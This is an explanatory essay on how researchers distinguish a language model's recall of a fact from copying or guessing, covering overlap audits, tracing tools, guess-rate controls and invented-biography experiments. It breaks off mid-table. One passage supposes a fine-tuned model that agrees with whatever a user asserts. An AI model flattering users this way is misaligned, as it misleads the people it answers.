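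An ability-based account can favour EQUATION despite its lower score, provided that the ability in question is handling new cases. If the scientists ask about 2.37 seconds, which is not in the table, EQUATION gives 27.5 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. But nobody could tell from LOOK-UP's 83% how well it handles new cases without knowing how many of the test's inputs were in its table. The same is true of a language model's score on questions that may have been in its training text.

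For ability-based accounts, it is hard to say which ability a set of right answers demonstrates. EQUATION may do well on heavy objects in a vacuum, but this doesn't show that it can deal with feathers. Defenders of model-based accounts have to explain why the contents of a system matter if they have no effect. People would hesitate to say that a man understood Newton's law of gravitation if he kept misapplying it, even if a scan showed that his brain encoded the law.

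Some philosophers add requirements about history or experience. The table applies all four ideas to Halvorsen.

| View | Question to answer | Evidence in the Halvorsen case |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based account | What can the system do? | Right answers to held-out questions about her country of birth and the language on her birth certificate |
| Model-based account | What is inside the system? | A structure that links Halvorsen to Lima and produces these answers |
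| Requirement about history | Did the ability or structure come about in the right way? | A causal chain from the subject itself to the model's training |
| Requirement about experience | Does the system have the relevant feelings or sensations? | None that anyone knows how to measure |

The requirement about history leads to an odd result when the person is invented. On one view of language, the name "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him. Some philosophers argue that language models belong to such chains through their training text, and others deny it. No chain leads back to Signe Halvorsen, because she never existed. Experiments with invented people can show whether a model's answer comes from a particular sentence, but they can't show that the model is connected in the right way to any real person. Chen and colleagues allow that the thing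 understood may be part of a virtual world, so perhaps the model could understand the researcher's fiction.

Experience seems more relevant to understanding grief or love than to knowing a birthplace. Chen and colleagues mention a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother is talking about the girl's experience, not her vocabulary. It would be strange to make the same objection to someone who has correctly worked out that an architect was born in Peru.

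Premise (6) is ability-based, and premise (5) adds a modest model-based condition by requiring that the stored fact produce the answer. A researcher who prefers a different mix of these conditions can replace (6), but should say so. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends studying how models work and finding concepts that fit them, instead of asking the yes-or-no question of whether they understand.

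### A table with no gaps

Asking LOOK-UP about a time that is not in its table reveals that it only looks up answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a far larger table (Block 1981, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*). To build the table, a large team lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

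When a user types a sentence, the machine searches this list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. Nobody could build the machine, because even if the user had just a thousand possible remarks at each of twenty turns, the list would have to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations. But Block's argument requires only that the list be finite, and it would be.

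This machine would reply sensibly to any remark, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant until one learns how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

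No question is new to Block's machine. However ingeniously a tester words a question about Halvorsen, the machine's table already contains it, along with its answer. Whether premise (3) holds therefore depends on what a system has stored, so a tester cannot establish it from the question alone.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this example, arguing that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, the toaster comparison gives no reason to look inside a system.

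Language models are not Block's machine. Millière and Buckner note that these models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model that composes most of its answers afresh may still reproduce a memorised sentence about one architect, so researchers need to check each fact separately to tell whether the model has only memorised it.

### The causal theory of memory

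Philosophers have had a similar argument about what counts as remembering. In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed that remembering an event requires more than having been there and now describing it correctly. The experience must also have caused the description through a memory trace, a lasting state it produced in the person. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, explain why with stories about a man named Roger, who goes to a magic show and later has an accident that erases all memory of his past.

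In the first story, the accident also makes Roger invent tales about his past, and by chance one of them matches the magic show in every detail. He attended the show and describes it correctly, but he isn't remembering it. Similarly, a model could have seen the Bergen sentence in training, kept nothing of it, and guessed "Bergen" from the name.

In another version, Roger had told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane tells him about it afterwards. Here the experience does cause the description, through Lane, but Roger has relearned what happened rather than remembered it. Similarly, a model that finds Halvorsen's birthplace with a search tool is not remembering it, even if the web page was also in its training text.

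On Martin and Deutscher's theory, Roger can still count as remembering the show however much Lane prompts him, as long as a trace of the show helps produce his answer. Similarly, a model's correct answer may still depend on a stored fact even when a researcher gives it a detailed question or the start of the training sentence.

Another story shows why the trace has to carry the right content. A hypnotist at the magic show leaves Roger highly suggestible. Lane later describes the show to him while he is still suggestible, and he believes all of it. The show changed Roger in a way that helps explain why he believes Lane, but the change contains nothing about the show. Fine-tuning could similarly make a model more likely to agree with its users. If a user then asks, "Halvorsen was born in Lima, wasn't she?", the model answers yes because of its training, but it would also have answered yes if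 the user had asked about Quito.

The theory fits language models imperfectly. Martin and Deutscher were writing about events that people had lived through, and a model did not witness Halvorsen's birth. It is more like a person who has read about her, a case that later versions of the theory cover by including remembered facts. Martin and Deutscher also require each trace to be distinct from the others, whereas a training step changes weights that help to predict many other kinds of text. This may not rule out applying the theory to models, because the philosopher Sven Bernecker allows a trace to be physically spread out, provided that its content is transmitted. *AI Engram* applies neuroscientists' criteria for identifying memories to the weights of trained networks, and reports removing a chosen concept while leaving the rest intact.

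Researchers also dispute whether the theory is true of people. Many memory researchers now think that people partly construct their memories when they recall them, and some philosophers no longer think remembering requires a trace at all. If those philosophers are right, even "Roger remembers the magic show" does not imply that a stored trace produced his description. Because "remembers" might not imply (5) even for people, anyone who wants to claim (5) for a language model has all the more reason to state it outright.

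### Tests made for people

These premises may look like a double standard, because they demand more of a model than a teacher demands of a pupil. If a teacher asks where Halvorsen was born and the pupil says "Lima", the teacher marks the answer right without asking the pupil to show that it depended on a stored fact.

A teacher can move on after a correct answer because she already knows a good deal about pupils. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that tests for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the person has not memorised large parts of the internet. When such an assumption fails for a pupil, the teacher changes the standard, and people accept this as fair. For example, if she finds out that a boy saw the answer sheet the night before, she will set him a different question.

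Chen and colleagues make the same point about the American bar exam, which people must pass to practise law. A law graduate's high score is good evidence of legal understanding because people who score well usually also know the subject, have some experience and can handle new cases. They cite a result that puts GPT-4 in the top 10%, but GPT-4 has no legal experience and may not generalise as well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often correctly answer "keystone" questions, which would show that a person had grasped a concept, without having grasped it themselves. The models tested are more than a year old, so how often this happens may have changed, but anyone who infers an ability from a score still has to argue that the two are connected.

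The objection is right about "knows", though. People say that a pupil knows where Halvorsen was born even if the pupil has never heard of Peru. Premise (6) should not be a condition for saying that a model knows or remembers a fact, and the first five premises do not include it.

### When the test is at fault

A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, just as a nervous student can fail an exam on a subject she knows well. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticise researchers for being quick to doubt a model's successes while taking its failures at face value.

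Sometimes the form of a test hides a model's ability. Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better English, and by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better command of grammar than the answers did. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but Lampinen noticed that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

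A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its calculation before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

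Memorised answers can interfere with a general method that a model has already learned. Researchers trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. The network developed a general method, but for a while it still answered new sums poorly because the sums it had memorised earlier interfered. Anyone who tested it at that stage would have concluded that it had learned everything by rote.

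The six premises are compatible with all this, because they state the conditions for claiming success. If a model fails the paraphrased question, the researcher cannot claim recall for that question, but she has not shown that the fact isn't stored in the model, since another method might still recover it.

But if every failure can be blamed on the test, no result could count against the claim that a model knows something. Researchers can guard against this by deciding in advance what help the model will get and reporting its score with and without that help. The help must not contain the answer, or the model will be in the same position as Roger after his talk with Lane. Researchers can also put the training sentence in the prompt and ask the question again. If the model still can't name the language on Halvorsen's birth certificate, the question is too hard for it or badly worded, and its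 earlier failure doesn't show whether it stored the fact.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's method because humans do it differently. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no human would use that procedure, while a model with a giant table of memorised sums cannot. The six premises don't require a model to find Halvorsen's birthplace the way a person would.

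### Goats and measurement criteria

De Wynter, an AI researcher at Microsoft, would say that the premises are still too vague. In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), he built and trained a simple neural network inside a 1999 strategy game. He made it out of digital goats, according to 404 Media's *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is 'Age of Empires II'*. He argues that the same computation could run on many materials, including LEGO, and that people would describe its behaviour differently depending on which material they saw. For example, they might say a chatbot's answer shows understanding, but see only goats in the game.

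He argues that experiments which begin by assuming language models have human attributes, or that they lack them, reach circular or uninformative conclusions. He proposes starting instead from the "null" assumption that there is nothing unique about language models, and demands explicit criteria for whatever the experiment is supposed to measure.

Premise (6) falls short of this because "uses the fact in other inferences" leaves open which inferences, how many, and how often the model has to get them right. Two researchers could accept the premise and still disagree about every model they tested. The premises list what to establish, and researchers have to choose the questions, controls and pass marks for each experiment.

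If a herd of goats carried out the Halvorsen model's calculations with the same weights, it would answer "Lima" to the same questions and get the same scores. Researchers could report those scores without deciding whether the herd can understand anything.

Criteria also have to fit the kind of claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on research that describes AI systems in human terms, warns that a probe's accuracy is not enough to support a causal claim. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. If a probe finds "Lima" in the activations, the information is there, but the answer may not have depended on it. The paper accepts that people may have to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic, but it does not accept weaker evidence for the scientific claims themselves.

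### Two sentences rewritten

Chen and colleagues recommend five steps for claiming that a system understands something: name the system, name what it is supposed to understand, choose an account of understanding, check that the evidence fits both the account and the breadth of the claim, and only then make the claim. Naming the system matters because a model with a search tool may pass a test that the model alone would fail. Most of these steps also apply to claims that a system remembers something.

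Take a sentence that could appear in many papers: "After fine-tuning, the model remembers where the architects were born." With invented numbers, a fuller version might read:

We fine-tuned the model on 200 sentences of the form "X, architect of Y, was born in Z". We invented the architects and buildings, and picked each city at random from a list of 60. We then asked, "What is the birthplace of the architect X?", a wording that was not in the fine-tuning text, with the search tool off and no documents in the prompt. The model named the right city for 164 of the 200 architects. We also picked random cities for 200 invented architects who were not in the text, and the model named the city we had picked for 3 of them.

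The cities were drawn at random, so the names give no clue to them, and a score of 164 can hardly come from anything but the training text. The 3 matches in the control group are about what chance would produce with 60 cities. The question was a fairly close paraphrase, and nobody tested harder ones.

The other sentence makes a bolder claim: "The model has not just memorised these facts but understands them." It could become:

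We asked the same model, "What language is probably on X's birth certificate?" The fine-tuning text did not mention languages. The model gave the main language of X's city of birth for 118 of the 200 architects, up from 31 before fine-tuning. When we put the sentence about X in the prompt, it gave that language for 192.

Guessing would give a score of 31, which is well above zero because many of the cities share a language. The model scored 192 when it was given the sentence, so hard questions or gaps in its knowledge of languages explain few of the 82 failures. On an ability-based account, 118 out of 200 might count as partial understanding of where the architects come from. Someone with a model-based account would first want measurements from inside the model.

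## Checking test questions against the training text

The researcher who fine-tuned a model on text she wrote about 200 invented architects knows what that text said, but nobody has read the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. If a large model names the birthplace of a real architect, it may have copied the answer, recalled the fact or guessed. Researchers can partly tell these cases apart without training a model, by searching the training text to see whether the model could have copied the answer and using control questions to see whether it could have guessed.

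### How an overlap audit works

Overlap means that a test question, its answer or a close paraphrase appears in the training text. To audit a test, a researcher searches the training text for each question, sorts the questions into overlapping and clean ones, and scores the model on each group separately. Here are invented results for two models on the same test.

| Questions | Number | Model A right | Model B right |
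|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 600 | 540 (90%) | 372 (62%) |
| Clean | 400 | 60 (15%) | 228 (57%) |
| All | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |

The two models have the same total score, but model A's score drops sharply on the questions it could not have copied. Its total also depends heavily on how many questions overlap with the training text. If 900 of the 1,000 questions had overlapped, model A would have scored 82.5% and model B 61.5%.

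The search is the hard part because the sentence about Signe Halvorsen and the question "What is the birthplace of the architect Signe Halvorsen?" share no run of words longer than her name. Searching for "Lima" alone would return a vast number of pages, some of them not about the city.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) checks test questions in three steps against the 97 million web documents used to train nanochat, a family of small open models. For each question, a keyword search picks out the 100 most promising documents, and a program keeps those that contain the answer. A language model then reads the 256 words on either side of the answer and judges whether the passage answers the question. For a question asking whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, the listed answer was Rihanna. The search found her name in a sentence about Icelandic musicians, which the language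 model rejected. Of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, 73.9% had their answer somewhere in the retrieved documents, and 66.2% passed the final check.

A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered 19.6% of these supported questions correctly and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. The audit looked for documents that state the fact, not for the test question itself, and a model that has learned facts from its training text should do better on facts stated there. The gap is therefore not evidence of copying. Copying becomes a plausible explanation when the audit finds the question, or something very close to it, together with the answer.

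### Repeated questions in three quiz sets

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) looked for repeated questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA (from trivia websites) and WebQuestions. Each dataset has a training part, for fine-tuning a model, and a test part. The datasets' creators had split the questions at random, and no question appeared word for word in both parts.

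A program that matched answers found that 63.6% of the test answers in Natural Questions also occurred in the training part, as did 71.7% in TriviaQA and 57.9% in WebQuestions. People had to match the questions, because automatic methods miss paraphrases and report false ones. Three annotators took 1,000 test questions from each dataset and compared each one with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. They found duplicates for 32.5% of the questions from Natural Questions, 33.6% from TriviaQA and 27.5% from WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 duplicate pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, like "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

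The scores on Natural Questions show how much this mattered.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, answering from its weights | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| T5-11B, a much larger model, answering from its weights | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, with Wikipedia search | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
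| Program that prints the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The last system slightly outscored BART, although it can only copy. Someone who saw only BART's score of 26.5% might have concluded that it had stored about a quarter of the facts in the test.

The fall from 67.6% to 0.8% still overstates the role of copying. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are likely to recur in the training questions, so the clean questions tend to have more obscure answers. Fusion-in-Decoder, which could look facts up, also did much worse on the clean questions. The audit also covered only the fine-tuning questions, so a fact behind a "clean" question may well have been in BART's pretraining text.

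### Overlap without copying

A model may answer an overlapping question correctly without copying the answer, since it might have known it anyway. How much overlap helps also depends on how the model was trained. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added 50 test questions with their answers, from each of five question sets, to the training text of six models. They then trained several versions of each model, varying how strongly the loss pushed it towards confident predictions. Every version had the same exposure to the leaked questions, so an audit would have found the same overlap in each. Accuracy on those questions rose as that push got stronger, by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range, while accuracy on the other questions stayed about level.

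Rewording the overlapping questions can help test for copying, because a model that copied should do worse on a new wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also often fail the original wording and then get a paraphrase right, which copying cannot explain. A tester should therefore count the changes in both directions. If rewording turns 80 right answers into wrong ones and 70 wrong answers into right ones, the model is mostly sensitive to wording. If only 5 wrong answers become right, copying is a much better explanation.

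Finding a fact in the training text doesn't show that the model stored it, either. *MAPLE* (2026) tests models on facts whose supporting sentences appear word for word in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a later version of the open model OLMo. It warns that the weights may still encode such a fact only weakly or not at all.

### Paraphrases that a string search misses

Many audits look only for shared runs of words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) follows a rule from the developers of GPT-3 and flags any test item that shares 13 consecutive words with the training text. It then scores the models again without the flagged items. In nine of its twelve tests, the rule flagged fewer than 0.3% of items. But the rule can miss items that are in the training text. The paraphrased question about Halvorsen is only nine words long, so a 13-word rule could not flag it however often it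 appeared there.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, the next model in the series, and all the text from its later training stages. They converted each passage and test item into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and used these to find the passages closest to each item. They then used a language model to check whether each of those passages set the same task as the test item in different words, or a more general task that included it.

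They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the filters that developers normally use to remove test questions caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, in the data for one of the last training stages. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

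Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had kept out. If this happens in an ordinary audit, the overlap makes even the clean questions easier, so the gap between the two groups understates its effect. The problem should be smaller for isolated facts, because a model can reuse a method on a new puzzle but can't use Halvorsen's birthplace to work out Maren Tveit's.

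For factual questions, *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) searches the pretraining text both by keyword and by meaning, then labels each question as answerable or unanswerable based on the results.

### Facts that the training text repeats

An audit can also count how often a fact occurs. In NanoKnow, the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on facts supported by more than 50 documents as on facts supported by one to five. The smallest models got almost nothing right and did no better on the more frequent facts.

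Is this dependence peculiar to facts? Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four kinds of task, using the Pythia models and their public training text of about 207 billion tokens. They looked for pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often each pair occurred in the same document. For "Signe Halvorsen" and "Lima", the estimate would be:

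expected probability of "Lima" = times both occur in one document / times "Signe Halvorsen" occurs

If her name appeared ten times, eight of them with "Lima", the estimate would be 0.8. The researchers then checked whether the model assigned higher probabilities to answers with higher estimates. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

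The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, at more than 0.35. It was weaker for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where it exceeded 0.25 for subjects that mostly require knowledge. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The GSM8K result is weak evidence, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Larger models depended more on the counts for TriviaQA but less for MMLU.

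Wang and colleagues call this correlation "distributional memorization", which gives "memorization" another meaning. The correlation does not distinguish rote memorisation from a well-learned fact. If 500 documents gave Halvorsen's birthplace in 500 different wordings, a model would probably complete the training sentences and also answer new questions about her, whereas it might do neither if only one document gave it. Its success at both tasks would therefore rise with the number of documents. The researchers acknowledge that better scores on frequent material could also come from better generalisation.

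### Tracing an answer to documents

Tracing tools start instead with something a model has already written. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches each response against the full training text of OLMo models, which runs to 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in that text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find the longest match for a piece of the response, the program looks up where that piece would fall in the list and checks the neighbouring entries. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds.

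In one of the team's examples, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in web pages that a user could open and check. In another, the model solved a maths competition problem, and its calculation of how many ways there are to choose 4 things out of 10 appeared symbol for symbol in the training text. Anyone who did the calculation in the usual notation would write the same line, so the match is weak evidence of copying. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

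*InfiniSearch* (2026) gives an example of exact matches that were irrelevant. OLMoTrace found documents containing the exact list of symptoms a model had written, but they were about completely different causes. Exact matching is useless for a one-word answer like "Lima".

Other researchers try to estimate which passages affected the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text. Their method, TrackStar, calculates the gradient for a passage and the gradient for a question with its answer, then compares the two:

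influence = g(passage) · g(question and answer)

Here each g is a gradient that has been compressed, corrected for weights that change a lot on any text, and scaled to the same length. The dot product is large when the two gradients point in the same direction, so a training step on the passage should also make the answer more likely.

The researchers compared TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search, which was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and the keyword search's by only 0.83. So the passages that stated a fact were often not the ones that raised the probability of the right answer most. These two sets of passages became more alike as models grew and had more training.

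The extra step shows how a passage would affect the finished model, not quite where the model originally got its answer. A passage from which it learned the fact early on may have little further effect. Some of the influential passages were also plainly irrelevant, but others could help explain the model's answers. When the model correctly completed a sentence saying that a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about an American professor called Alemayehu Mariam. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that such answers may be guesses based on names.

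### Right answers that need no stored fact

Researchers noticed this kind of guessing soon after they began to test language models for facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and found that Google's model BERT did well on it. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) reported that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

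They removed questions whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. They also asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common in, and removed the question if the right answer was among its top three replies. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. A version of BERT that received a code for each person or thing in place of the name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions were not simply harder. As with the Bergen sentence, BERT may still have stored some of the facts behind the deleted questions.

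A model can also score well by giving the most common answer. In LAMA, the five most common answers to each type of question covered 48% of the cases on average. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a similar test in which all the answers to a type of question were equally common, so that the top five covered less than 8%. The five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52% of its output, and its score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new test.

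The answers BERT tended to give depended on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to name where people had worked, BERT got 11% right with the prompt "X used to work in" and 40% right with "X was born in". The second prompt asks about birthplace, but it happens to make BERT more likely to name the cities that are common answers in the test. Cao and colleagues also found that adding background text to the prompt helped mainly when that text contained the answer or allowed BERT to reconstruct it.

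BERT is tiny by current standards. Larger models have stored far more facts, but they can use the same cues. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as recalled. For 510 of them, the model could have used a shortcut based on the prompt (335 facts), the name (155) or both (20).

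They then tried to collect cleaner examples. They counted an answer as a random guess if it appeared among the model's top three for only one of several paraphrases, and as confident if it appeared for at least five. They counted an example as exact recall only if the answer was confident and correct, showed no sign of a shortcut, and was about a subject with many Wikipedia page views. They used page views as a proxy for how often the training text mentioned the subject.

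The examples of shortcuts used invented people and places. GPT-2 XL confidently made "Serok Nuvrome" a citizen of Ukraine and "Balo Windhair" a citizen of Canada, and placed "Olre Hellspirit" in Hell. All three answers were guesses, since there were no facts to recall. The filters missed some shortcuts, such as when the model assigned an invented "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer.

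### Measuring the guess rate

Questions about invented people also make good controls for questions about real ones. For each real architect in a test, a researcher can make up another with a similar name and ask the model where each was born. The guess rate is the share of invented architects for whom the model gives the real counterpart's birthplace. This controls only for cues in the name, so other kinds of cue need their own controls.

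| Possible cue | Control question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The name sounds Norwegian | "Where was the architect Ingrid Solvaag born?" (invented) | The same city as for the real architect |
| One answer is the commonest | "She was born in" | The same city with no name given |
| The answer is part of the name | "Which company makes the Apple Lantern?" (invented) | "Apple" |
| The question lists possible answers | The same format, about events after training ended | Right choices well above zero |

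The guess rate can then correct the score. Suppose the model has stored a share k of the facts and always answers those correctly, and guesses the rest with a success rate of g. Then:

score = k + (1 − k) × g, and therefore k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

If the model gets 70% right on the real architects and the guess rate is 40%, then k, the share of facts it has stored, is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 50%. This estimate assumes that the facts the model has not stored are as easy to guess as the controls. It also averages over answers, although some, like Bergen, are much easier to guess than others.

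Multiple-choice questions are especially easy to guess. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on some questions drawn from passages in its training text and others about events after March 2025, when the model was released. The largest version answered 80 to 83% of the first group correctly and 44% of the second. The researchers had removed every recent question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once in eleven attempts without the options, so the 44% must come largely from luck and from ruling out wrong options.

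If 44% were also the guess rate for questions from the web part of the training text, the formula would reduce their score of 80% to about 65%. This estimate is rough because the recent questions came from different sources and the filter had removed the ones easiest to guess.

### Closed training sets

Most of these audits used OLMo, Pythia or nanochat because anyone can search their training text. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish theirs, and findings about small open models may not carry over to the commercial ones. When the training text is closed, dates can partly substitute for searching it. MAPLE, for example, tests Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on facts from a copy of Wikipedia that is older than the models. Those facts were probably in the training text, but nobody outside the companies can check. The page views used by Saynova and colleagues are an even rougher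 substitute.

Developers can check their own training text. The report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes finding questions that the model could answer only with a search tool, then checking whether the useful pages were missing from the training text or the model had failed to learn from them. The team used those pages only for diagnosis. Using them to select training text would have tailored the model to the test. Outsiders must either trust such results or train a model on facts they have written themselves, as with Halvorsen.

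## Experiments that vary how an invented fact is taught

A researcher who invents a fact knows every sentence about it that the model saw, so she doesn't need to audit the training text. With a real fact, even filtering the test questions out of the training text can still leave similar questions in. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a filter for "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" could miss the same question in French or in broken English, or a question about where Lincoln grew up.

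Because researchers fully control the text, they can also teach one fact in several ways and compare the results. Most compare repeating a sentence with rewording it. *The Future of Facts* (2026), for example, trains models on several paraphrases of the claim that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and leaves all questions about the cure out of the training text.

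### 100,000 biographies

Many later experiments follow a 2023 design in which Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people. A program drew each person's date of birth, city of birth, university, subject and employer at random, so that none of these facts could be guessed from the others. The employer determined a sixth fact, the city where the person worked. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and goes on to describe her childhood in Princeton, her studies and her job at Meta.

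The researchers trained small models on these biographies and nothing else. The main model had 124 million weights and went through the collection about 540 times, until it could complete the facts in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the model what kind of answer each question needed, but none of the answers in the test.

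The model answered questions about the people in the fine-tuning text almost perfectly. For the others, it averaged 9.7% across the six questions, and even that overstates its ability to recall their facts. It got 33% of the birth dates right, but the birth date was always the first fact after the person's name. A model could also score 13.7% on the city of work by always answering "New York". Those two scores alone would produce an average of 7.8%. A model with 682 million weights failed in the same way after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

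Next, the researchers changed the biographies but kept the length of training the same, so a model trained on five biographies per person saw each one about a fifth as often.

| Training text | Right answers about people not in the fine-tuning text |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
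| Five per person, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |
| One per person, with questions about half of the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the words. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that if the employer always comes after the birth date and the university, the model can learn to predict "Meta" from that combination without ever connecting it to Anya Forger's name, which is all a question supplies. When the order varies, the name is the only clue that always comes first, and their probes confirmed that the model then links the facts to the name.

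The same thing could happen with Halvorsen. In the training sentence, "architect of the Corvane Tower" comes between her name and "Lima", so a model that has seen only this sentence may have linked Lima to the tower. The paraphrased question, "What is the birthplace of the architect Signe Halvorsen?", doesn't mention the tower, and a model could fail it for that reason alone.

The last row of the table shows a remedy other than rewording, in which questions and answers made up 80% of the training text. The model learned in an odd order, first picking up the facts about half of the people from the questions and only later connecting them to the biographies. The researchers compare this to a pupil who studies to pass the test. But the model could not have copied its answers about the other half of the people, because the questions about them were never in the training text.

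Not every fact has to be reworded. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and reordered biographies each. The original people still had a single biography, with its sentences in random order. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, the model's accuracy on the original people was 86.8%, up from 4.4% without the celebrities. In a similar experiment with more natural biographies, adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities did not produce this benefit. A model trained on many varied biographies may therefore need only one sentence about Halvorsen to answer questions about her, so an audit that finds only one wording of a fact in the training text does not show that the model learned it by rote.

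*Hubble* (2025) tested rewording under more realistic conditions, with biographies scattered through 100 billion tokens of training text. Overall, testers could extract personal facts more reliably from models trained on the original biographies than from models trained on paraphrases. But when testers supplied only the person's name, the 8-billion-weight model did better when trained on paraphrases. The 1-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases could not produce the facts when it had to write the answer itself. So the benefit of rewording depends on the size of the model and the form of the question.

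Rewording also has a limit, even when it works. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reused the biography design, and its models answered questions about single facts almost perfectly but did no better than chance on questions that combined two or three facts.

### A metal that melts in the cold

Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no general knowledge, so they couldn't have been expected to work out much from a new fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) instead started with finished Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and taught them invented facts that mostly contradict how the world works. One such fact is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C.

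The researchers compared two ways of teaching each fact. In repeated statement training, the model repeatedly saw the same sentence in two fixed formats. In varied example training, it saw 24 different texts, including rewordings, questions with answers, a scenario that spelled out one consequence, and contrasts with what people normally expect. Both took 24 training steps. The researchers then asked the model five types of new questions, with no documents in the prompt.

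| Type | What the question asks about Zorvathine | Required answer |
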